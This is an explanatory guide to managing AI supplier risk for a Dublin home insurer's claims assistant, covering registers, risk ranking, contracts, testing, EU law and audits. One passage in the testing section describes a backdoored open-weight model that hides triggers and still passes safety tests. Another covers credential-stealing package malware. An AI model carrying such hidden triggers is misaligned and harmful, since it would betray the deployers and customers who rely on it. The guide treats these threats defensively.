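Suppose a home insurer in Dublin has built its own claims assistant, which handles 60,000 claims a year. A customer describes a burst pipe and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The insurer's server runs a free open-source gateway, which passes requests to two models. The first, an open-weight model, reads the photographs and invoice. The insurer fine-tuned it on 20,000 old claims, and an inference provider runs it. The second, a closed model rented from its American developer, drafts a reply and suggests a payment for an employee to approve. A review company in Manila reads the conversations that a filter flags as threatening, distressed or possibly fraudulent, about 40 a day.

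The insurer can look for its suppliers by submitting a fake claim under an unusual invented name, then searching for that name in the server's records, the suppliers' control panels and the files that reviewers can open. This is better than searching its invoices, which would miss the gateway, because it is free, and any AI tool that an employee had started using without permission. The insurer should also check which outside addresses its server contacts.

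### The register

In this register, "tested" means the insurer checked the answer itself, "contract" means the supplier has promised it in writing, and "told" means the insurer has only the supplier's word for it.

| | Model developer | Gateway | Inference provider | Review company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it holds | 30 days of conversations (contract) | Keys to both models; its server also has a password for the claims database (tested) | 30 days of uploads, the 20,000 old claims and the custom weights (contract) | Accounts that can open the whole claims database (tested) |
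| What it can change | Every draft reply and suggested payment (tested) | Anything passing between the insurer and the models (tested) | The amounts read from invoices (tested) | Whether a suspicious claim reaches the fraud team (tested) |
| What stops if it fails | Drafting (tested) | The whole assistant (tested) | Reading of documents (tested) | Review of 40 conversations a day (tested) |
| Which law binds it | US law, and EU law for its European business (contract) | A free licence that disclaims liability (tested) | US law, and EU data-protection terms (contract) | Philippine law, and EU data-protection terms (contract) |
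| Its own suppliers | Nineteen on a public list; labelling companies unknown | Several dozen packages (tested) | One cloud company (told); others unknown | None (told) |

The evidence for each answer matters as much as the answer itself. "None (told)" means only that someone at the review company said it used no subcontractors, so the insurer should ask for that in writing. "Unknown" is also useful because it shows the insurer what to ask next. An AIBOM can fill in much of the bottom row for software, but not for people.

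The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider what else someone could work out from their data. In a home insurer's claims, for example, the photographs show what a family owns and where they keep it, and a claim for hotel bills shows that the house is empty.

### Ranking by consequence

The insurer's database holds seven years of claims, or 420,000. This is how the insurer ranks its suppliers:

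1. **The gateway.** Malware in it could steal the database password and both model keys, and could alter replies. In Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys*, the advice to users of the poisoned LiteLLM package was to delete it and replace their credentials immediately.
2. **The review company.** One bribed reviewer could copy claims from the whole database or clear a fraudulent one.
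3. **The inference provider.** A breach there could expose 20,000 old claims and a month of photographs.
4. **The model developer.** It holds about 5,000 recent conversations. It could also change every draft, but employees check the payments.

The free program has the highest priority and the best-known company the lowest. The eight-country guidance also advises giving priority to suppliers with critical security functions, and storing keys is such a function.

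The insurer ranks by consequence first because it can check consequences itself. It can count the claims an account gives access to, but it can't observe how likely a reviewer in Manila is to take a bribe. This approach can rank far-fetched scenarios too highly, since almost any supplier could conceivably ruin a customer. A sensible rule is to include only harms that have already happened somewhere similar. All four suppliers meet this test. Attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice in 2026, criminals bribed Coinbase's support agents, thieves took customers' data from Fireworks, and Anthropic's customers suddenly lost two models in June.

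Different kinds of harm are also hard to compare. No formula can determine whether leaking 5,000 conversations is worse than losing the assistant for a month. The insurer's directors should decide, because they will be accountable for the result.

### The trouble with multiplying chance by loss

Many organisations instead give each supplier a single number by multiplying the chance of a breach by its cost. Suppose a security adviser estimates that the gateway has a 2–10% chance of a serious breach each year, and that such a breach would cost $1–5 million.

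| | Loss of $1 million | Loss of $5 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% chance | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% chance | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The expected loss is $20,000 to $500,000 a year, a 25-fold range. Multiplying the midpoints, 6% and $3 million, gives $180,000, but that figure is no better supported than $50,000 or $400,000. If the adviser estimated a 1–5% yearly chance of a $2–8 million loss from the review company, the expected loss would be $20,000 to $400,000 a year. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the adviser can't tell from them which supplier is the bigger risk.

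Scoring chance and loss from 1 to 5 hides this uncertainty without reducing it. A supplier that scores 1 for chance and 5 for loss gets the same total as one that scores 5 for chance and 1 for loss, although the first might bankrupt the insurer and the second might cause a minor nuisance every year.

Estimates are more useful when they inform a particular purchase. Suppose a monitoring service for the gateway costs $60,000 a year and would halve the chance of a breach. It pays for itself if the expected yearly loss without the service is above $120,000. If a breach would cost $3 million, that means a yearly chance above 4%. The adviser then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 4%, which is still difficult but easier than estimating it with no starting point.

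Some decisions need no estimate. For example, removing the database password from the gateway's server might take a programmer an afternoon, so the insurer should do it.

### Data to withhold and keys to narrow

The register shows that two suppliers can reach far more than they need. The insurer can fix that without asking anyone's permission.

| Supplier | Claims exposed now | Change | Claims exposed afterwards |
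| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | 420,000 | Replace the database password with keys that each open one claim and then expire | About 160 for each day an attacker stays |
| Review company | 420,000 | Copy flagged conversations into a separate queue and delete them after 30 days | About 1,200 |
| Inference provider | 20,000, plus about 5,000 recent uploads | Delete the old claims once training has finished | About 5,000 |
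| Model developer | About 5,000 | Choose a plan that stores no conversations | Those it is processing at the time |

The inference provider moves up to second place, above the review company. The insurer could reduce its exposure further by shortening the 30 days, if the provider allows it.

The insurer can also replace customers' names and addresses with placeholders before sending text to the closed model, then restore them in the reply. It can remove bank details from the reviewers' queue, since reviewers don't need account numbers to decide whether a message is a threat. It should set a hard spending limit on each model key.

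These changes could make fraud harder to spot, because a reviewer who can't look up a customer's earlier claims may miss someone who has claimed for the same carpet three times. The insurer's own fraud team could make that check, but this would give the team more work.

### Contract terms

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests several terms for contracts with AI suppliers, including audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on using the customer's data for training. The insurer might ask for the following.

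| Subject | Term | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subcontractors | A full list, 30 days' notice of any addition, the same duties for each of them, and a right to leave without penalty | The customer has no contract with a fourth party |
| Breach notice | A warning within 24 hours of a suspected breach, then daily updates | Fireworks first told Notion that only test data was affected, and corrected this four days later |
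| Audit | The latest independent report every year and, after a breach, the investigators' findings | A yearly report may not cover the part that failed |
| Use of data | No training on claims without written consent | The supplier may change its standard terms |
| Changes to the model | Notice before a version changes or disappears | The insurer needs time to test the replacement |
| Ownership | A right to leave and recover data if a competitor buys a large stake | Meta bought 49% of Scale AI |
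| Exit | Return of the custom weights, then deletion of all data, with written confirmation | The supplier may close, as Sama is doing |

The term on data use guards against a supplier changing its policy without the insurer noticing. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) describes a scenario in which a model operator changes its terms so that it can train on customers' data unless they opt out. Someone at the insurer should therefore read each supplier's notices, which often go to whichever employee opened the account.

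A contract can't undo a leak, and any compensation may cover little of the loss, because suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the insurer pays the inference provider $60,000 a year and a breach costs $3 million, it would recover at most 2% of the loss under such a cap. The insurer has no negotiated contract for the gateway, so it has to rely on its own precautions or buy a supported version.

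### What large and small customers can demand

Google planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI in 2025, more than 3,000 times what this insurer pays its inference provider. A supplier will rewrite a contract for a customer that spends as much as Google, but it will probably offer the insurer only its standard terms.

| Demand | A leading developer | The insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the work happens | Can require labellers to use its own platform or a secure room | Can require reviewers to use its own queue |
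| Inspection | Can send its own staff | Usually reads an existing audit report |
| Subcontractors | Can veto them | Can object, and leave if the supplier ignores the objection |
| After a breach | Can speak to the investigators | Usually gets the same email as every other customer |

The Coalition for Secure AI advises customers to ask a model's host for cryptographic proof that its machines are set up as it claims, reports from vulnerability scans, evidence of access controls and monitoring, and independent security assessments. A leading developer might get all of these, but the insurer will probably get only the assessment and perhaps a summary of the scans. Asking is still worthwhile, because the insurer learns something useful even if the supplier can't name its own cloud company.

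A customer's bargaining power depends on more than its size. A developer that needs 5,000 doctors next month may have only two or three vendors to choose from, while a small customer can be important to a small supplier. If the insurer provides a tenth of the review company's revenue, it can ask that company for a lot, but it has little leverage over the American developer, which would hardly notice losing its business.

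Small customers also have an advantage in that they can often do without an outside service. The insurer can decide not to send photographs to anyone and have its employees read the invoices as before, but a frontier developer can't easily do without human judgement.

### Tests before updates

The insurer should install an update on an isolated test machine first, run old claims with known outcomes through it, and watch which outside addresses the machine contacts. The old claims should include some that the insurer rightly refused, because a model that approves everything would pass a test made only of valid claims.

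An attack in May 2026 shows why watching the network matters. Attackers put malware in a version of the Python package of Mistral, a French model developer, in a campaign that also hit 42 packages from TanStack and 65 from UiPath. According to LiteLLM, the malware stole credentials and, on computers in certain regions, had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete everything. A tester in one of those regions would have had an 83% chance of seeing no deletion after one run, and a 16% chance after ten, assuming the runs were independent. A tester elsewhere would never have seen it. The credential theft would have been easier to notice, because the malware had to send the credentials over the network.

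The open-weight model needs a different check. OWASP describes an attacker who fine-tunes a popular open model to do well in a specialist field such as insurance, makes sure it scores highly on safety tests, hides triggers in it, and publishes it for companies to download. A home insurer could easily be tempted by a free model that seems to understand insurance. Fine-tuning the original developer's release in-house, as this insurer did, would be safer.

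### Rehearsing a cut-off

The eight-country guidance recommends an incident response plan for the AI supply chain. The best way to find out whether a plan works is to try it on a quiet morning. The insurer might pretend that the inference provider has just reported a breach, and then:

1. cancel every key the provider holds, and check that each one no longer works;
2. redirect the assistant to a fallback, which may be another provider or simply employees;
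3. ask the provider to delete the insurer's data;
4. write a first report to the regulator;
5. time each step, and write down who was needed.

The check in the first step is there because of the master key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke.

A rehearsal tends to reveal ordinary problems. The only person who can cancel a key may be on holiday, or a forgotten test program may contain a second copy of the key. The insurer may also find that it can't run its custom model elsewhere because the only copy of the weights is on the provider's machines.

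The rehearsal also shows whether employees can handle the claims without the assistant. With 60,000 claims a year, the insurer handles about 240 each working day. If the assistant saves 15 minutes per claim, employees would need an extra 60 hours a day without it, or about eight more people. The insurer could perhaps manage that for a week by borrowing staff from other departments. If a test with 20 claims showed that the assistant actually saves 45 minutes per claim, the insurer would need about 24 more people and should pay for a second provider.

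### Four guides, and what they leave out

Several free guides give more detail. NIST AI 600-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in July 2024, covers twelve subjects in generative AI risk, including suppliers.

| Guide | What it asks a customer to do | What it covers on labelling | What it covers on moderation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Question vendors, identify subcontractors, plan for incidents and put security in contracts | Inaccurate labels as a cause of poor data | Nothing on moderation companies |
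| NIST AI 600-1 | Keep lists of approved suppliers, write contracts that allow evaluation, and prepare fallbacks, including manual ones | Wrong labels in the datasets used to test models | Human review of some outputs, but little on the companies that provide it |
| OWASP | Vet suppliers, read their terms, keep an inventory and test models for the intended use | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
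| Coalition for Secure AI | Demand evidence from hosts, record where data and models came from, and verify signatures | People who clean and label data may introduce errors, by accident or on purpose | Mainly software filters |

The eight-country guidance is the best of these for a first assessment. It gives a key question for each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A manager can send these questions to a vendor without understanding the details. The Directorate's March 2026 revision added advice on updating an organisation's existing risk management. OWASP's page is short and suits programmers. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the most technical detail, and NIST is strongest on fallbacks.

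All four pay little attention to the companies that employ labellers and moderators, because they grew mostly out of software security, which deals with code, files and machines. An insurer could follow all four and complete its software inventory without asking who in Manila can open its claims database. Plexal and GCSCC cover labelling better, since they treat annotation companies as a place where accountability gets lost, but they focus more on bad labels than on theft.

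So the insurer has to write its own questions for the review company:

- How many of our records can one person open in a day, and who notices if that number jumps?
- Can people bring phones to their desks?
- How soon after someone leaves do you close their account?
- Does anyone else employ some of the people who do our work?
- How can a worker report a problem to us directly, without going through a manager?

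It could put similar questions about labelling to the model developer, though a small customer may not get an answer.

### What the law makes suppliers disclose

European law already gives the insurer some of this information. The main duties, as of December 2026, are these.

| Law | Duty | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's permission to use subcontractors, and must report breaches to the customer without undue delay | Since May 2018 |
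| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and exit plans for important services | Since 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and most must give documentation to companies that build on their models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
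| AI Act, chatbots | People must know that they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |

Under the GDPR, the insurer can give general permission for subcontractors in advance, as most customers do. The supplier must then tell the insurer about each new subcontractor so that the insurer can object. The supplier must also allow audits, so even a small customer has a formal right to audit it.

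If a breach puts people at risk, the insurer has to tell the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours and limiting it to serious cases, so the insurer should check which rule applies before it writes its plan. The supplier has to tell the insurer about a breach "without undue delay", which sets no fixed deadline, and that is a good reason to put a 24-hour limit in the contract.

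In January 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a company for the names of those who received their data, unless the company can't identify them or the request is excessive. A policyholder could therefore ask which company in Manila read her messages, and the insurer could use the register to answer.

DORA requires a register similar to the one in this example, but it covers only contracts for technology services, so the free gateway might not appear in it. It is also unclear whether the register would cover a review company that mainly supplies people. DORA does help small firms bargain, because suppliers that want European financial customers have to offer the terms it requires.

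The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include pricing life and health insurance but not handling home claims. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. An insurer that uses AI to price health cover should check the current start date.

None of these laws requires a developer to publish the names of the companies that labelled its data. The GDPR applies to a labelling company that handles personal data and requires the developer to have a contract with it, but the developer's customers have no general right to see that contract. The insurer can more easily find a moderation company that reads its own customers' messages, because that company has to appear on a list of subcontractors.

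### Do questionnaires and audits prevent breaches?

Security questionnaires and outside audits probably prevent some breaches, but the evidence is weak and LiteLLM's experience is discouraging.

Insurers have some of the best data on whether security questionnaires and certificates predict incidents. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that said they used automatic tools to lock down their computers' settings were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. The British government similarly reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Answers and certificates can therefore help identify safer suppliers, but these figures don't show that filling in the form made anyone safer, because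 careful companies are more likely to lock down their computers and apply for certificates. A better test would be to audit a random selection of suppliers and compare their breaches with those of unaudited suppliers a few years later.

Companies usually demonstrate good security with a SOC 2 report, in which accountants assess their controls, and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that LiteLLM had both when attackers put malicious code in its package in March 2026. LiteLLM had obtained them through Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved whatever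 they received. Delve's founder denies this, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

LiteLLM left Delve for its competitor Vanta and promised to use an independent auditor. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces LiteLLM's new report. "Type 2" means the auditor tested the controls over a period, usually several months, rather than on a single day.

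An honest audit might have prevented the March attack. TechInformed notes that SOC 2 has a criterion on managing vendors, and a curious auditor might have asked why a scanner could read the tokens for publishing releases. But auditors look at only a sample of controls, and this one might not have been included.

The October attack is a harder case for audits, because LiteLLM relaxed its rule on approving releases only days beforehand. An auditor who finished in September could have correctly reported that the strict rule was in place.

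A more basic problem with questionnaires is that vendors receive too many of them. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers and 300 employees, roughly the size of Fireworks, and every customer sends a form that takes four hours to fill in. Answering them all would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working full-time for a year. The provider would therefore send everyone the same prepared answers, whatever each customer most needs to know.

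A few specific requests are more informative than 200 yes-or-no questions. Almost any supplier will answer yes to "Do you restrict access to production systems?" If the insurer asks how many people can publish a release, and when the supplier last revoked someone's permission to do so, a careless supplier will have trouble answering.

### The audits promised to the White House

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have since agreed that each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor safety by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired in December may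 therefore start work before the company has settled its standards. No date has been set for finishing the audits.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the commitments also don't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a good report, or agree to a scope that excludes the biggest risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells such audits and benefits if the rules favour established firms.

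For customers, the scope of the audit matters most. The accord covers the developers' own safeguards, so an audit of how well a company monitors its models might not include the vendors that label its data or read flagged conversations. If the insurer's model comes from one of the six companies, the insurer should ask in the new year who the auditor is, whether the audit covers suppliers, and whether customers can read the result.
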